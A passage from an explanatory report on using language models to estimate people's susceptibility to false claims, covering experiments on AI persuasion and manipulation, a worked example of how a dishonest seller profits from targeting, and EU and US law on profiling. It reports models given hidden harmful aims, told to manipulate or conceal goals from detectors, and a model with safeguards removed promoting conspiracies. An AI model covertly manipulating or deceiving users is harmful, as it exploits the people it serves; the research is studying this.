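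Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, found a similar tendency in conversations between language models. Models that knew a simulated target's weaknesses used more unethical persuasion, even when their goal was harmless. Both studies measured what models write, so neither can show whether a real customer would have given in.

Outsiders can detect some of this behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained a program on labelled replies to distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales talk. It was 83% accurate when it read both the customer's message and the reply, while general-purpose language models reached at most 62%. But detectors trained on openly pursued goals could barely detect whether an assistant had a goal when the operator had told it to conceal one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register such goals.

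### How far manipulation moves real people

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured changes in belief among 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave the model a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none, and randomly chose whether it received the participant's profile. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, and a harmful aim doubled the odds of a move towards the harmful belief.

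The researchers then asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. They repeated the test with a profile that included age, income, personality and moral values.

| Model | Correlation with actual change, without and with profile | Average error in points, without and with profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460, 0.453 | 14.3, 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384, 0.424 | 15.6, 15.3 |
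| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409, 0.410 | 15.9, 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436, 0.430 | 16.6, 15.9 |

Only DeepSeek's correlation clearly improved with the profile. The errors were also large. A program that predicted no change for anyone would have been off by 15.7 points on average, about the same as three of the four models. The correlations show that the models could partly distinguish large changes from small ones, but some of that ability may come from the initial ratings, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. The models were also given the whole conversation, so a manipulator could not use even a good prediction here to choose whom to approach.

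Shen and colleagues also tried existing methods for detecting manipulative language. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how far beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.137.

A much larger experiment found the same gap between manipulative language and its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read information cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden aim. In roughly half of the conversations, the researchers had also told the model to use manipulation.

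On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative language when it had this instruction and 8.8% when it did not. Yet the instruction made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds or acted on the model's advice. With the instruction, the model did strengthen more people's existing views on investments and reverse more people's preferences between supplements. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in belief, but may not have caused it.

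Results from India differed from those in the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a measure of how easily people yield in one country may not apply in another. The case that matters most for an estimate like Ruth's is highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, which Akbulut and colleagues left to future work.

### Whether a better profile means stronger influence

The largest test of whether knowing more about people makes them easier to persuade, as fears of profiling usually assume, found only a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some had also learned from data that included age, gender, party and other details. Personalisation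 moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method or study showed an effect above one point.

A conversation with a model that had only been told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points. Personalisation added about a twentieth of that. Telling models to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points, over five times as much as personalisation. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who wants to spread false information may therefore gain more from a model that produces many plausible claims than from a detailed profile of each reader.

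Other experiments have found larger benefits from personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages tailored to people's personality or values outperformed generic ones, and a debating experiment in which GPT-4 did better than human opponents when it had demographic information about the other side. Jiang and colleagues report that without this information GPT-4 only matched the humans, which suggests that the data helped. But few studies have tested the question directly. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly personalised the messages.

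A wrong profile can also be worse than no profile. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) showed American readers short appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5. Each appeal was generic, matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or matched to a person with the opposite traits. Readers could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals matched to the reader raised no more than generic ones. The table gives the results of the second experiment, with 642 people.

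| Appeal | Share of bonus donated, all writers | Persuasiveness of AI-written appeals (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the reader | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Matched to someone else | 11.0% | 4.55 |

Suppose a charity profiles its readers and gets 80% of them right. If the other 20% receive an appeal meant for the opposite type of person, the average persuasiveness rating is 0.8 × 4.93 + 0.2 × 4.55 = 4.85, slightly below the generic appeal. But the charity still raises more money, because its readers give 13.2% of their bonus instead of 11.1%. They would give 12.4% even if half of the profiles were wrong. Real errors would usually be smaller than a complete reversal, and the first experiment found no such gain, so these calculations don't show whether profiling works. But a sender who looks only at donations can profit from profiling that irritates many recipients.

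Responding to what a person has just said is a different kind of personalisation. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effects lasted two months. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that such corrections stopped working when the model had to persuade without arguments or evidence. If Ruth explains which ingredient worries her, a system can address that worry without knowing her party, age or score for openness.

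### How a weak estimate can pay

An estimate that is nearly useless for judging Ruth can still be profitable across a mailing list. Suppose a dishonest seller has ten million addresses, and a false claim persuades 1% of the most susceptible tenth to buy something and 0.1% of everyone else. A model ranks people by susceptibility with a between-person correlation of 0.25. At that correlation, about 19% of the people it flags belong to the most susceptible tenth.

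| Who receives the message | Buyers |
|---|---|
| One million people chosen at random | 1,900 |
| The million people with the highest estimates | 2,710 |
| All ten million | 19,000 |

Using the model brings in 810 extra buyers, although 81% of the flagged people are outside the most susceptible tenth. If a thousand messages cost a dollar, the seller spends $810 on messages to the flagged people outside that tenth. If each sale earns $20, the extra buyers bring in $16,200, so the model pays for itself as long as scoring the whole list costs less than that. The seller can earn this money without knowing whether the estimate for Ruth was right.

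The last row shows a limit of this argument. When messages are almost free, the seller earns most by writing to everyone and needs no profiles. Estimates become valuable when something restricts the number of messages, such as the price of advertising, a spam filter or the time a human scammer can spend on each reply. Cheap language models weaken the last restriction, which gives scammers less reason to choose victims carefully.

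People who use the estimates to protect others cannot ignore their mistakes as attackers can. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this imbalance. Attackers can easily vary their content and try again, while defenders have to verify claims and lose users' trust when they wrongly flag something. If a platform used the same model to restrict what a million people could read, it would wrongly restrict about 810,000 of them.

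### The costs of protecting people by profile

No experiment described here measured what happens to people whom a system labels as gullible, so the harms discussed below are likely but untested. The first is stigma. A record that Ruth probably believes false claims could outlast the conversation that prompted it, and a relative, employer or official who saw it might discount what she says about other matters. If she complained about a real side effect of a drug, they could take the complaint as further proof that the label was right.

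Condescension can spoil even accurate help. If a health service gives Ruth a shorter explanation because a model rated her as gullible, it has decided, without asking her, what she can understand. She may also resent the method once she finds out about it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research finding that people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in chatbot answers, but that their trust fell once they knew. This research concerned advertising rather than health advice, but a service that depends on trust has more to lose from a similar reaction.

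Shen and colleagues point out that steering someone away from a choice they have thought about can benefit society and still be paternalistic towards that person. Suppose Ruth has read about a vaccine's side effects and decided to wait a month. A chatbot that secretly aimed to raise vaccination rates would be working against her decision, even if the aim was good. An assistant that openly recommends the vaccine and explains why leaves the decision with her.

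Withholding information does the most direct harm. Suppose a platform hides doubtful health posts from the 100 people in every 1,000 whom a model rates as most susceptible. Each of them would otherwise have seen ten false posts and ten true ones, and the filter removes eight of the false posts and one of the true ones. Together they lose 100 true posts, 81 of which would have reached people the model had wrongly flagged. One of those posts might be a warning about a contaminated medicine, and nobody in the group can object because they do not know what is missing.

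The platform would also not protect the 81 people in the most susceptible tenth whom the model missed. Repeated warnings could also harm the people it flagged by making them distrust everything, as Dan does.

### Help that needs no profile

A correction can reach everyone who has seen a false claim, whatever their estimated susceptibility. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argued for or against a conspiracy theory and moved beliefs in both directions. Everyone it had talked into a theory then learned that it had misled them and received a rebuttal of each false claim. Their belief fell below where it had been before the conversation. This correction required knowing exactly which claims each person had heard, which a platform can often record, but not who was gullible.

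Strong believers may not need separate treatment either. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), conversations with a language model corrected financial misconceptions about equally well however firmly people held them. The effect varied with financial sophistication, and the researchers ask whether simpler or more complex explanations would help. A system could offer both kinds of explanation and let the reader choose.

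Measures applied to everyone can also fail. Reminders to think about accuracy worked in one experiment described earlier but had no reliable effect on the human participants in the mega-study of digital twins. No study described here compared helping only people with high estimated susceptibility to giving everyone the same help.

A rough calculation shows what such a study might find. Suppose a correction prevents a false belief in 20% of the most susceptible tenth and in 5% of other people, and the estimates have a correlation of 0.25 with actual susceptibility. In a group of 1,000, sending the correction to the 100 people with the highest estimates prevents about eight false beliefs. Sending it to everyone prevents 65, or 6.5 for every 100 people. Targeting therefore makes each message only about a fifth more effective, and someone must first profile the whole group. That gain doesn't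 justify the profiling for a note beneath a false headline, which can be shown to more people at almost no extra cost.

The case for targeting is stronger when help is scarce. If a clinic's nurse has time for only 100 conversations, choosing people by estimated susceptibility would prevent about eight false beliefs, compared with about six or seven if people were chosen at random. The clinic could instead invite everyone. That avoids labelling anyone, but the people who come may be those who need the conversation least.

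Using a model to choose which rumours to answer avoids most of these problems, and the model is better suited to this than to ranking people. The nurse could write clear answers to the most misleading rumours and give them to every patient. Ruth would receive the answer about vaccine ingredients along with everyone else, and could ask to speak to the nurse if she was still worried.

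## Privacy, consent and the law on profiling

A system can give every patient the same answer without any information about Ruth. If it first estimates how susceptible Ruth is to false information, it has to use her posts for a purpose she probably never considered. This can invade her privacy even if every post was public.

### What an inference adds to public posts

Ruth posts about her grandchildren, her old bus route and the price of her pills, mostly for friends and neighbours. A model that reads all her posts can estimate her age, party and susceptibility score, none of which she published. She could not choose to withhold this information because she did not know her posts revealed it. The commenter whose complaint about a "hook turn" led GPT-4 to place them in Melbourne probably did not know they had revealed their location either.

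A neighbour who reads Ruth's posts and privately decides that she is gullible has hardly wronged her. The neighbour needs an evening to read them, knows Ruth well enough to recognise a joke, and will probably forget the matter. A company, however, can use a model to judge a million strangers this way, store the results and sell them to people Ruth has never met. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. By that standard, Ruth's friends may read her complaint about drug companies, but an insurer should not buy a score derived from it.

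A wrong inference can harm Ruth as much as a right one, because other people act on the score whether or not it is true. If a clinic gives her a shorter explanation because of her score, she loses the same information in both cases. A false inference is also hard to rebut. If a model wrongly concludes that Ruth is unvaccinated, she can disprove it only by showing her vaccination record, which she may want to keep private. A correct score carries a different risk, since a swindler can use it to find a real weakness.

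### Volunteers and strangers

Most of the people in the studies described so far had agreed to take part in research. Consent is less clear for the 1,384 Twitter users studied by Alizadeh and colleagues. They had volunteered their usernames for a survey in 2018, seven years before the researchers had web-browsing models look up their accounts and guess their class and politics.

The researchers defend using the accounts without asking the participants again. They argue that the posts were public, the risk was minimal, and X's terms of service allow the company to train models on them. They also argue that the estimates added nothing new, because the participants had already reported their age, gender, class and politics. This last argument is the best one, but it works only for volunteers. For a stranger, the model's guess may be the only record of her politics. The argument from X's terms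 is weaker, because the use of someone's posts to train one model does not show that she agreed to be assessed by another.

Alizadeh and colleagues had one of the original survey's researchers, who already held the data, run the queries and replace the usernames with codes before sharing the output. But the queries contained the usernames, so OpenAI, which runs the two models used for this test, must have received them.

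A stranger profiled from a username alone has agreed to nothing, and whoever asked for the profile may store it under that username.

### Showing people what a model infers

In *The Neighborhood*, presented at the social media conference ICWSM in 2026, Yu, Símon and Wilson let people see such a profile of themselves. They told 262 participants only that they would be trying a new social network. Each participant created an account and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. All other users were bots, whose posts and replies came from a language model.

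The researchers then told participants that a model could infer personal traits from this activity, and asked for a second consent before running it. Participants could refuse without penalty, and 44 (17%) either refused or did not go ahead. The other 218 agreed and received a report in which GPT-4o estimated their age, gender, region and personality.

The model's inferences matched the details participants had given the recruitment site in 78% of cases for gender and 43% for age, although the paper describes the inferences as highly accurate. If the reports used the same five age bands as the researchers' preliminary test, about half of the participants were probably between 27 and 45, so always guessing that band would have been more accurate than the model. Participants rated the region estimates more highly than those for age, but some had typed their region into their profile.

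More activity did little to improve the reports. The number of actions explained less than 1% of the variance in participants' ratings of the model's accuracy (correlation 0.093). People with more than 25 actions tended to get worse reports, probably because many of them had liked posts indiscriminately.

Correct inferences left some participants surprised, impressed or intrigued, and others "freaked out". Some were glad that the model had described them accurately. Wrong inferences caused little distress. Some participants had expected them because they had entered false details, and several were pleased that the model had underestimated their age. But a wrong age in a private report does no harm, and people might react differently if their employer received a report describing them as gullible.

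Before they saw the report, most participants had described themselves as very protective of their data. Afterwards, 56.7% expected to think more carefully about what they did online. Yu and colleagues did not follow them up, so it is not known whether they became more careful. Posting more carefully may also offer only limited protection, because people cannot easily tell which details a model will use.

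### Profiling under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, covers organisations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It would usually not cover an American company's profiling of Ruth in Ohio, but it could cover the company's profiling of her cousin Linda, who uses the same platform in Ireland.

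Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests, reliability or behaviour. Computing a susceptibility score fits this definition. The score is also personal data, even though Linda never supplied it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that the term includes opinions and assessments about a person.

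Whoever calculates the score therefore needs a legal basis. The most likely are Linda's consent or a legitimate interest that requires the processing and that her own interests do not override. She has a right to know about the profiling and to see her data, and in many cases to object or have the data deleted. She can also demand the correction of inaccurate data, but this is difficult for a prediction because no document records how readily she believes false claims.

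Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health and sex life, and to data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or ethnic origin. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In C-184/20 (August 2022), the EU Court of Justice decided that this protection also covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Because the declarations named spouses and partners, readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The Court ruled that publishing these names counted as processing sensitive data, although no declaration mentioned sexual orientation.

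In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A model's inference about which party Linda supports is therefore political data even if it is wrong.

The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The exception clearly covers a public post in which someone names their political party. It probably does not cover a party that a model infers from forty of their posts about farming and church, because they never stated it. The Court of Justice of the EU has at least refused to read the exception broadly. In *Schrems* (C-446/21, 2024), it held that a man's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

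Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. In C-634/21, a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the bank made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A supplier of susceptibility scores could therefore be responsible under Article 22 if an insurer relied on them to turn people away.

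These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, one amendment would have excluded some data from the definition of personal data even if someone could use it to identify a person. That could have exempted some companies that hold scores under codes instead of names. The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would, however, allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models under new safeguards.

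The Commission also wanted to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The Council's first draft dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft report in the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league was still urging legislators to protect citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the existing GDPR still applies in early December 2026.

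### Bans on manipulation and limits on advertising

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Two of the bans, in force since 2 February 2025, concern manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that the first, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
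2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's examples include a system that causes significant harm by tailoring persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploiting individual vulnerabilities. If a seller's chatbot deceives Linda and she stops taking her heart medicine, all four conditions are probably met. The fourth condition probably isn't met if she only loses 20 euros on a useless herbal tea. The ban applies even if nobody intended the harm, and it protects people of any age or background.

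The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, the Commission counts cognitive and emotional susceptibility as vulnerabilities. This may include gullibility, but only when it stems from one of the three causes. The ban therefore clearly covers a swindler who targets people with dementia, but not one who targets Carl, who believes nearly everything for no known reason. Whether it protects someone who left school early is open to dispute, because education is not on the list but could form part of a social situation.

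Ranking people by susceptibility makes this ban hard to enforce, because the model's score does not show why a person ranks high. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*.

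A third ban, on social scoring, applies when someone rates people over time by their behaviour or predicted personality, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated setting. An employer who rejected Linda because of a platform's susceptibility score would risk breaking this ban.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these bans unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The amendment also lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. An auditor who needs users' politics or ethnic origin to test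 for shifted scores may therefore be able to use that data lawfully, under strict safeguards, though the amendment does not oblige anyone to run such a test.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, as defined in the GDPR, even if the user consents. Article 28 forbids them to show any advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

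The regulation on political advertising (2024/900), which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter still. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political messages only if the data came from the person, the person gave separate and explicit consent, and the targeting involves no profiling with sensitive data. A campaign therefore could not lawfully target Linda using a model's guess at her party, even if the guess was accurate.

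### A platform that scores users to correct vaccine claims

Suppose Linda's platform scores every user's susceptibility to false claims about vaccines. It uses the scores only to show users with high scores a clearly labelled correction with links to the evidence.

| Question | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Is the scoring profiling under the GDPR? | Clearly yes |
| Does the platform have to tell Linda about it? | Clearly yes |
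| Is gullibility in itself sensitive data? | No, it is not on the list |
| Is an inferred party or religion sensitive data? | Yes, even if the inference is wrong |
| Is a score for believing vaccine claims health data? | Disputed |
| Is it political data? | Disputed, and depends on the claim |
| Does Article 22 cover the decision to show a correction? | Probably not, because the effect is small |
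| Do the AI Act's bans on manipulation apply? | Almost certainly not |

The GDPR defines health data as data that reveals something about a person's state of health. A person's susceptibility score for the claim that vaccines are toxic arguably fits this definition, because someone who believes the claim is probably unvaccinated. The Court accepted a similar deduction from a partner's name in the Lithuanian case. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as the customer's health data even though the medicine was only probably for that customer. A counterargument is that belief is not a state of health, since a vaccinated person may accept the claim and an unvaccinated person may reject it. No ruling described here settles how probable a deduction must be for the data to count as health data.

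If the platform argued that a score with a between-person correlation of 0.25 is too inaccurate to reveal anything about Linda, it would weaken its case for needing the score. If it relies on a legitimate interest, it must show that the profiling is necessary, and a score that reveals almost nothing can hardly be necessary. Showing the correction to everyone who saw the false claim is also an obvious alternative.

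Whether the score is political depends on the claim. Believing the factual claim "This vaccine contains toxins" is not obviously a political opinion, but believing "The government invented the danger to control people" comes much closer to one. If the model uses Linda's inferred party to calculate the score, the platform is processing political data whatever the claim is about.

Article 9 may apply because of the posts the model reads, whatever the score reveals. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. A person's last few hundred posts are likely to mention an illness, a church or an election. The platform would then need an exception for the posts as well, and explicit consent is the safest.

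The corrections themselves are less of a problem. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Commission regards persuasion as lawful if it is transparent, supports free and informed consent and complies with other laws. A labelled correction that includes its evidence fits this description much better than a chatbot that secretly steers Linda towards a vaccine.

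Other details could change the answer. If a health ministry pays the platform to show the corrections, they become advertisements, and the platform may not target them using sensitive data, even with Linda's consent. If a party pays for them during a referendum on compulsory vaccination, the rules on political advertising apply too. If the platform is a very large one (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) and recommends corrections in users' feeds without payment, it must offer a version of the feed that is not based on profiling. If the platform starts automatically suspending accounts with high scores, Article 22 becomes much harder to avoid.

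### The United States

Ruth has fewer rights than Linda because the United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so a platform can usually infer something about her health without being subject to it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a platform breaking its own privacy promises.

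State laws fill part of the gap. Under California's privacy law, personal information includes the inferences a business draws to build a consumer's profile, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them. Whether Ruth can do the same depends on her own state's law.

The Constitution may also limit laws against profiling. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing, because it violated freedom of speech. A company that sells susceptibility scores could cite this ruling to challenge a law that restricted its business. A court might still treat a score that describes a private person's weaknesses differently from a record of what doctors prescribe.

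### What safeguards fail to prevent

Consent protects the people who are asked for it, but researchers can build a method from the answers of 1,000 volunteers and then apply it to a million people who never consented. Volunteers may also reveal information about others. The health survey used by Choi and colleagues, for example, also covered participants' contacts, so a profile built from such a survey could describe people who did not take part.

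Reporting only group averages hides individual scores as long as the groups are large and stable. Suppose a report gives an average of 0.400 for the 50 users in Ruth's town, and a later one gives 0.394 for the 49 who remain after she closes her account. If the others' scores have not changed, Ruth's score was 50 × 0.400 − 49 × 0.394, or about 0.69. Group averages can also harm people without exposing anyone's score. If a newspaper reports that the town is gullible, employers elsewhere may assume that anyone who comes from it is probably gullible.

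Deleting a stored score doesn't erase the copies that others have bought or undo the decisions they have already made. It also doesn't stop someone from calculating the score again while the posts remain online. Ruth could delete the posts too, but archives and other people's screenshots may preserve them.

Limits on release mainly protect research data. Yu and colleagues did not publish their participants' data, and Alizadeh and colleagues worked with coded usernames. Coded usernames give little protection if outsiders can repeat the coding, because they can code a list of known usernames and look for matches. A secret key prevents this. Withholding data and coding usernames do not keep the method secret, and a published prompt is often enough to repeat a study on other people.

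Companies that offer language models could also make them refuse to profile people. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend restricting profiling in public products while keeping controlled access for verified researchers. In their tests, GPT-4o, o3 and Llama-3-8B-Web never refused to look up an account. A refusal triggered by usernames would stop casually curious users, but not someone who has already collected the posts and submits them as ordinary text. It might also stop Ruth from finding out what a model infers about her. Because Llama-3-8B-Web is an open model, people who run their own copy can remove any restriction its developers add.
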